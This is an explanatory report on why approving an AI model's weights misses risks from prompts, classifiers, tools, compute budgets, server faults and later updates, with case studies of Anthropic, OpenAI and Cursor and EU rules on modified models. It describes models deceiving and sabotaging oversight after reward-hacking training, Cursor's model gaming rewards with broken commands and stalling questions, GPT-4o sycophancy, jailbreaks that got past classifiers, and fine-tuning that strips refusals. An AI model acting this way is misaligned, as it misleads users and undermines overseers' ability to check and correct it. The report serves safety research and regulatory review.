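A reviewer of Tern's deployed system examines the weights and everything around them, including the rules about who gets access. The reviewer can test the system as customers use it and find out whether its safeguards work, which nobody can learn from a weights file. But the developer can change almost any part of the system in an afternoon, and each change can alter the risk without changing the hash of the weights.

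An approval of the deployed system would therefore need an inventory listing the hash, the text of the prompt, the version of each classifier, the tools, the model that answers when a classifier is triggered, the most computing power a task can use, and the kinds of users allowed.

One product may need several inventories. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The API blocked those requests by default, and outside developers had to set up any fallback themselves. Anthropic also planned a version for approved biologists, with the biology safeguards turned off but the cybersecurity safeguards left on.

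### The system prompt

Before the release, Anthropic tested Fable 5 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm with simulated users. The model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and in 96% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service. Even with margins of error of 14 and 6 points, the two ranges do not overlap.

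Anthropic's reviewers had found faults in the model's responses, such as offering a diagnosis the user had not mentioned, and the company rewrote the prompt to discourage them. The new prompt did less to stop the model endorsing self-harm as a way of coping. It may also have made the model slightly too cautious. On a separate set of sensitive but harmless requests, the model refused 0.01% without a prompt and 0.49% in the chat service.

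A reviewer who tested only the chat service would have seen the better results. Other companies build products on the API and write their own prompts, and Anthropic can only encourage them to include similar instructions. A company that ignores the advice may give distressed users a system that performs much closer to the 58% result.

A new prompt can also make a system worse, as xAI's did when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The harm may have little to do with the subject of the edit. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a prompt instruction for Claude Code, its programming tool, to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced the quality of the tool's code, though an inspector reading it would have had little reason to object. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

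### Classifiers and routing

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The probe only works on the model it was built for, so a developer that replaces the weights also has to rebuild the probe, and a reviewer can't approve the model and its safeguards separately.

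Anthropic gave several models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 (the version of Fable 5 for vetted users) succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5 because its classifiers consistently detected such tests and routed them to Opus 4.8. If they always did so in time, they would reduce successful exploits by about nine-tenths without any change to the weights.

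The classifiers do not always act at once. In another exploit test, they flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but only after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had often done some of the work by then.

Attackers also try to disguise their requests. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into pieces and start again when a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

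About 100,000 attempts in a public contest produced only two successful jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. This seems more reassuring, but the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards and a probe of its own. Reviewers of safeguards, like reviewers of checkpoints, may therefore be relying on tests of a version that differs from the released one.

The released version also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. By then, flagged requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A question about a blood test that an older model would have answered in June could now get an answer from Fable 5. The product had the same name, and Anthropic mentioned no new weights.

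Some safeguards are hard to classify as part of either the weights or the software around them. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the first version of Fable 5's system card, where Anthropic described hidden limits on help with developing rival frontier models. The company could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations as it ran, or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually adds a small set of trained weights to the original ones. It expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Two days after the launch, the system card instead described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

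An inspector who hashed only the main weights file could have missed a small add-on file that changed the model's answers for certain users. The inventory for Tern should therefore include anything that alters the weights or activations while the model runs.

### Tools and computing budget

Tools can make the same weights considerably more capable. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 questions about dense professional documents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the grading criteria without tools and 87.6% with Python and an image-cropping tool. Some of the gain may have come from having more of the documents to work with, because Anthropic truncated the largest files in the test without tools.

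A developer can also run several copies of a model as a team. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, a single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%, while a lead agent that delegated work to others scored 93.3%. Anthropic estimates that a team of ten in a different arrangement was about 2.7 times as fast as one agent, though it used more tokens. Speed can add to the risk even when ability stays the same, because defenders have less time to notice an attack.

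The computing budget matters most on long and difficult tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much models improve when they can use more tokens on each task. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models on five tests and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the models received feedback on each answer, either whether it was correct or a partial score.

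| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
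| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of error of about 10 and 11 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring also favours large budgets, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. A hacker can usually find the right answer among several by testing whether each exploit works, but someone asking a medical question may have no way to tell which answer is right.

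Hacking is also where extra computing power seems to keep helping. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier tests in which ten models attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving at the limit. The researchers calculated the rate of improvement as follows:

gain per tenfold increase in tokens = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

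Suppose Tern solves 57% of the puzzles with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. Dividing the three-point difference by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a gain of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that rate continued, Tern would solve about 70% with 500 million tokens. Such curves often flatten, so this is a rough guide, but the 60% the reviewer recorded is clearly not Tern's upper limit.

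A developer that raised the token budget after the review could make Tern more dangerous without training it further. The reviewer should therefore report a curve of scores at different token budgets and note where it was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually did better and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of each new generation's ability.

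Developers sometimes reduce a deployed model's reasoning budget. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), this was one of three changes, none of them to the model's weights, that led to six weeks of complaints about quality.

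### Faults on the servers

A system can also change because of an unnoticed mistake. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made Anthropic's models give worse answers. The company attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" in a postmortem that InfoQ (2025) summarised.

One fault sent requests to servers set up for inputs of a different length. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had handled a user's request, it would probably get that user's next messages too. An inspector who sampled requests at random could have measured a low average error rate and missed how badly the fault affected some users.

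Another fault, a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs (Google's AI chips), corrupted answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic was slow to find the full extent of the trouble. On 12 September it was still adding a model to the list of those affected in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

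These figures concern the quality of answers, so they don't establish that the models became less safe. But classifiers also run on servers, and a similar fault could cause them to let harmful requests through. Anthropic serves its models on several kinds of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. A reviewer of Tern would need to run a short set of tests on every platform and keep repeating them after release.

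Regular tests can miss problems. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults through its own use of the product or its evaluations. User reports are therefore useful evidence, although Anthropic initially found them hard to distinguish from routine complaints.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June as two configurations of the same model weights. In its launch announcement, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and initially limited Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

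Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar any foreign national from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. When an approval limits who may use a system, its practicality therefore depends on how well the developer can check users' identities.

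The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

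Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same work on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

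Both the safeguards and the terms of access changed before the models returned:

- **Weights:** Anthropic announced no change, although it did not state outright that they stayed the same.
- **Safeguards:** Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.
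- **Access:** On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the withdrawal after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who are not supposed to have them. His wording leaves open whether officials acted because of the new classifier or because they had reconsidered the original evidence.

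The order applied to both models, but a jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers had little bearing on Mythos 5, which had no such classifiers on cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, also returned first. Officials probably relied on different protections for each model, accepting Mythos 5 because only approved organisations could use it and Fable 5 because its safeguards would block dangerous requests.

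If the weights stayed the same, a regulator that had recorded only their hash could not have distinguished the Fable 5 it withdrew from the one it allowed back. The published documents would not have helped much either. Anthropic warned in the system card that its results for Fable 5 were a snapshot from early June, because prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models. The card's revision list, which ends on 25 June, does not mention the new classifier. Boeing's documents for the 737 MAX similarly fell behind when the company extended MCAS to low speeds, although Anthropic did announce its change publicly.

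### Whether safety is a property of the model

The June dispute raises a more general question about what a reviewer should judge. Some people argue that safety is not a property of a model at all, because the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who receives it and what they do next. Asking a model to find the flaws in a piece of code is routine work for the programmer who maintains it and a first step for someone planning to attack it, and both may use identical words. The resulting list of flaws is also far less dangerous if the maintainer repairs them before the attacker can use them.

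If that is right, inspecting the weights could never establish that Tern is safe, because the relevant facts are not in the weights. Training Tern to refuse every ambiguous request would also stop the programmer. The developer can do better by using facts about the user, such as a verified employer or a history of suspicious requests. Anthropic used roughly this reasoning to justify giving Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. The self-harm results also support the argument, because the same weights performed very differently with and without a prompt.

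The reply is that the dangerous abilities are in the weights and remain when the software around them is removed. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would not get its classifiers, so the stolen model would be much closer to the one that wrote Firefox exploits in 88.4% of attempts. Some of the company's staff may also be able to use the model without its public safeguards.

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritizing such attempts. Still, a reviewer who tested only the public version of Fable 5 would learn very little about how much damage a theft could do.

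This reply is a convincing reason to test the weights with the safeguards off, but it doesn't show that the weights have a fixed level of danger. Even in the worst case, the weights are part of a kind of deployed system, run by a thief who also needs chips, tools and software. The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a government able to use 50 million tokens on every hacking task would often get more from the same weights than a criminal limited to one million.

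The two positions conflict less once a reviewer specifies the danger. To find out whether ordinary customers can misuse Tern, the reviewer should attack the product those customers will use. To assess the danger from stolen or published weights, the reviewer should remove the safeguards and assume a capable user with good tools and a large budget. To assess harm to vulnerable users, the reviewer should test each product separately. Anthropic largely followed this pattern in June, when it measured Mythos 5's hacking ability without safeguards and tested conversations about self-harm both with and without the system prompt.

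### The combined approach in Europe

The European Code of Practice draws on both positions. It covers models, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as two versions of one model, and a developer could not avoid questions about the model's underlying abilities by pointing to the public version's classifiers. But the Code also calls for the system prompt, in line with its attention to the software and computing power around a model.

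For Tern, this would mean testing the model with few safeguards and then showing that the prompt, classifiers and access rules reduce the resulting risk enough. Reviewers could then find a dangerous ability in the weights even if the public product scored low, and they could still approve the product if its safeguards were strong enough.

The approach works less well for products that other companies build. Tern's developer can supply its own system prompt but not the thousands that its API customers will write, some of which will be careless or harmful. Apollo Research's tests of the early Opus 4 snapshot showed how badly a model can behave when it is too willing to obey such instructions. A reviewer could partly fill the gap by testing Tern with the developer's prompt, with no prompt, and with a deliberately harmful one.

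## How updates after review change a model

A developer can also train a released model further and serve the new weights under the old product name. If Tern's developer does this, an inspector will see at once that the hash no longer matches the approved one, but can't tell from the hash which of the reviewer's findings still hold.

Further training can give the model an ability it lacked during the review. It can weaken the model's refusals, so that more people can use the dangerous abilities the reviewer already knew about. It can also change how the model treats people whose requests are allowed. An update can make any of these changes without the others, so a test for one may miss the rest.

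### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one meant to have a more intuitive and effective default personality. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Engineers test many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combine them in one model. In the update it discusses, the adjustments were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

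Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it.

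The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could roll back the model because it still had the old weights and ran the model on its own servers.

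An outside reviewer who repeated OpenAI's formal tests would probably have approved the update too. The testers' unease was the best warning available before launch. OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a release even when the test results are good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

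### How much ability later training adds

Updates after pre-training can change what a model can do as well as how it behaves. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, yet it describes the newer model as substantially more intelligent. The difference must come from what Cursor did after it took the checkpoint. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, in one comparison of coding agents, Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings.

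OpenAI may have made much larger changes without pre-training a new base model. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from post-training. OpenAI does not say this in either of its accounts of the April update. If the claim is right, a rule that required a new review only when a developer pre-trained a new model would have missed all of those releases.

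*Thomson* (2026) measures the effect of further training separately from that of a larger computing budget. The original Qwen3.5-397B averaged 65.1 points across four groups of tests in a single pass, and 71.2 with about four times the computing power for each answer. A version with further training averaged 71.9 in a single pass. On these tests, the update raised the average slightly more than roughly quadrupling the computing power did.

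Gains may be largest where a computer can check the answer, since that makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A reviewer should expect hacking to be among the abilities that improve, because a program can usually check whether an exploit worked.

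Later training is limited in what it can add to a weak base model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a model that saw only error-free solutions to mathematics problems in pre-training and so never learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning could supply such skills only if it lasted about as long as pre-training. According to the paper, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning a model can already do, as is commonly thought, though very long runs can extend that reasoning.

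One explanation, from *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), is that reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. In experiments with artificial tasks, some small models could carry out every step of a solution but never combined the steps, and reinforcement learning did not help them. After a modest amount of training on combining steps, they sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

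Suppose Tern can perform each step of a cyberattack when a tester asks for it separately, but completes the whole attack in none of 300 attempts. If Qu's result holds for large models, which is uncertain, a small update could be enough for Tern to complete the attack. A reviewer would need to test the steps separately to know that Tern was close, because testing only complete attacks would give no warning.

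The update might use very little compute. Another 10^24 FLOP would add less than 1% to Tern's training total. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) gives such low-compute training as one reason not to rely on compute thresholds alone.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Removing a refusal generally takes much less training than adding an ability. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it answered nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that had no toxic content but taught it to put obedience first had much the same effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened the refusals, though less.

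Later experiments on newer models have found the same problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless datasets and gave them 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than its original. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on answers it had written itself, it complied much less often. The damage therefore seems to have come mostly from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

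Someone who checks only whether an update achieved its purpose can miss that it also weakened the model's refusals. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune* that training on harmless medical, legal or coding data can leave a model willing to comply with requests that the original refused. They also consider a single safety benchmark unreliable, so their software averages refusal rates across seven.

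Harmless data does not always have this effect. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the effect to poor training settings. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

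Frontier developers should also be able to preserve a model's refusals better than researchers did in some of these experiments. Fraser and colleagues deliberately left safety questions out of their training data, whereas Tern's developer could include refusal training in every update. So a reviewer has no good reason to assume that Tern will fail the refusal tests after an update, though it still makes sense to repeat them.

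### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the new data never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They also trained a control version of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

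| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code made all four models much worse, although none showed a detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge. Training on secure code left GPT-4.1 about the same and slightly improved GPT-4o, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models, so even a sensible update can make a model somewhat worse.

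Refusal tests may not reveal the problem either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and it began giving harmful answers to innocent questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Yet its responses to openly harmful requests in a standard test changed little.

The full effect takes a lot of bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. A developer would probably notice such proportions. But an internal signal associated with a "toxic persona" had already strengthened with 5% bad examples, when the model still passed the behavioural test. A reviewer with access to activations could therefore get an earlier warning.

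Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also studied a fault that is more likely in a real update. They trained a model in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious. Google and Anthropic have both found similar cheating in their own training runs.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is fairly predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the new training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that reviewers of an update could concentrate their tests on the kinds of request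 closest to the new data. They would need that data and activations from the version before the update.

There is less agreement about how easily a developer can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery in their Qwen model after only 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The two experiments used different models and data, so neither refutes the other, but a developer that reports a quick repair should have to show that it lasts.

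An update can also inherit a fault from software outside the model. During reinforcement learning, many developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful one was marked as better. A Llama-based reward model that had never preferred harmful answers then preferred them in 86.0% to 97.3% of cases, in seven subject areas outside its new training data. If Tern's developer used a reward model with this fault, the next update could teach Tern to behave badly even though the reviewed weights had been fine.

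### How often developers change their models

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. Anthropic updated its public flagship at a similar pace in 2026. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June, dated the Fable 5.1 system card twelve weeks later, and has since released Fable 5.2.

Named releases give only a minimum count of updates. In August, for instance, Anthropic's new biology classifier changed which model answered some questions, but the product's name stayed the same. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

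The weights of a typical frontier model stay frozen between updates. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model in a chat doesn't change them, and that this is partly a protection, because malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist if every comment changed it.

Cursor has come closer to continuous training. It turns users' interactions with Composer into rewards, trains the model on them and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting code, Cursor has reported that it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

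With this method, users kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, according to a summary by daily.dev. But the model also learned to cheat. It issued broken commands to avoid negative rewards and put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor's engineers noticed these behaviors in a product people were already using.

A pre-release review could not keep up with a developer that released a checkpoint every five hours. In the four weeks that the European Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations, the developer would release about 134 checkpoints.

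### Memory outside the weights

A product can also learn from its users without training. Many AI agents save notes, past conversations or facts about a user, and software adds them to later requests. AI Engineer, an educational site, distinguishes this kind of memory from learning in the weights, because the model stays the same. The first version of a test called Continual Learning Bench measured only memory methods such as notepads and saved conversations.

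Two customers could therefore get quite different behaviour from the same Tern weights if one had an empty memory and the other had a year of saved conversations in which Tern agreed with everything the customer said. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Neither a hash check nor a test that starts each conversation with an empty memory would reveal any of this. The reviewer should also run some tests with a long, realistic memory and compare the two sets of results. Shared memory needs separate tests because agents can combine what each has learned, as OpenAI's escaped agents did with their notes.

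Changes to a model's memory are easier to undo than changes made by training, at least in principle. A developer can delete a harmful note and leave everything else in place. It can't remove one learned behavior from the weights in the same way, so it has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint, which also loses any improvements made since.

### Gradual drift

Even if the developer tests every update, many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that when the reviewer approves Tern, it gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. Each monthly update then raises the rate by half a percentage point, and the developer treats any rise of less than one point as minor.

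| Version | Harmful answers | Change from previous version | Change from reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 2.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 2.5% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 3.0% | +0.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Update 6 | 5.0% | +0.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Update 12 | 8.0% | +0.5 points | +6.0 points |

After a year, Tern gives four times as many harmful answers as the version the reviewer approved, though every update has passed. If the developer had compared each update with the reviewed version, the second update would have reached the same one-point limit.

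The table assumes that the developer knows the exact rates, but in practice it has to estimate them, and small changes are hard to detect. With 1,000 test requests for each version, the standard error of the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% is about 0.7 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The difference between 2.0% and 8.0% is about six times its standard error, so the developer would almost certainly detect it. The reviewed version is therefore a better standard for comparison, and using it also makes the change easier to detect because the difference is larger.

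Random variation in training adds more uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same data with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer could easily mistake a real decline in safety for this kind of variation, or report only the best score from several runs.

Real updates do not all move a model's rate in the same direction. If each one raised or lowered Tern's rate by half a point at random, the rate would typically be only about 1.7 points from the reviewed version's after 12 updates. Steady drift is more likely when every update rewards the same behavior. For example, a developer that kept training on users' ratings could make Tern a little more agreeable each month.

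An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Tern might refuse 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests both before and after an update, even though it now answers 50 that it used to refuse and refuses 50 that it used to answer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting how often a model gets worse on individual prompts, instead of looking only at its average. For Tern, that would mean comparing the two versions request by request, with several answers to each, and examining the 50 new failures, which might all concern the same weapon.

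To make these comparisons, the developer has to keep the reviewed weights and rerun them alongside each update, with the same questions, settings and judge. It should also keep comparing each update with the previous version. If one update cut Tern's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1% and the next raised it back to 2%, comparing the second update only with the reviewed version would miss the increase.

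Frequent updates make each step very hard to detect. With a new checkpoint every five hours, Tern would have 144 updates in 30 days, and a rise of 0.05 percentage points in each would add up to 7.2 points. If the rate started at 2%, the developer would need more than 600,000 test requests per version to detect one such rise reliably.

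## When a changed model needs a new review

No regulator could repeat a four-week evaluation after every edit to a prompt, but the GPT-4o update shows that reviewing only entirely new models would be unwise. Regulators need a rule that identifies the changes that matter, like the FAA's division between major and minor changes. Europe, California, New York and the leading developers have each written such rules for AI, and the rules often lead to different conclusions about the same change.

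The rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. In European law, whether a changed model is still the same model mainly determines who is responsible for it. The European Code of Practice addresses whether the old evidence still supports the model's use, and the American state laws address whether the public should get a new report. An updated model can therefore be legally the same model and still need a full reassessment.

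### Changes by the original developer

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define a single model very broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the developer, or someone working on its behalf, does to it later is part of the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this definition because developers distil, quantise and merge weights so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, the final version states explicitly that further development by the original provider never creates a new model.

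Tern's base model, its finished version and all its monthly updates are therefore one model in Europe. The same reasoning could cover much larger changes. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's base model, the Commission would presumably treat them all as versions of one model.

The developer still has to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. It also can't avoid these duties by keeping an old name for a much-changed model.

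The broad definition has an odd effect on older models. If a model was on the European market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. On a literal reading, the developer could keep training the model until it was far more capable and still have until August 2027 to comply.

It is also unclear whether Tern's developer would be starting a new model or further developing the old one if it began a second large pre-training run from Tern's existing weights. On this question, the guidelines specify only that the compute used to produce the existing weights counts towards the new total.

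### Changes by another company

Companies also train other developers' models further, as Cursor did when it built Composer from Moonshot's weights. Under the AI Act, this can produce a new model, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is then responsible for compliance.

In the Commission's view, the other company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (The provider is the party with legal duties for the model.) The guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change:

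compute used for the modification > one third of the original model's training compute

Suppose another company licenses Tern's base model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and trains it further with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is one third of the original compute, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company is well over it. If the company starts from the finished Tern instead, the original compute is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold rises to 6 × 10^25. The same amount of further training would then equal the threshold but not exceed it. Since the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, whether the company exceeds the threshold in a case like this could depend on how each company estimated its compute.

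If the company can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute Tern took, it has to use a limit of one third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is one-eighteenth of the limit that applies to the finished Tern when its compute is known. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning would be far below the limit if Tern's developer had disclosed its compute, but above it if the developer had kept the figure secret.

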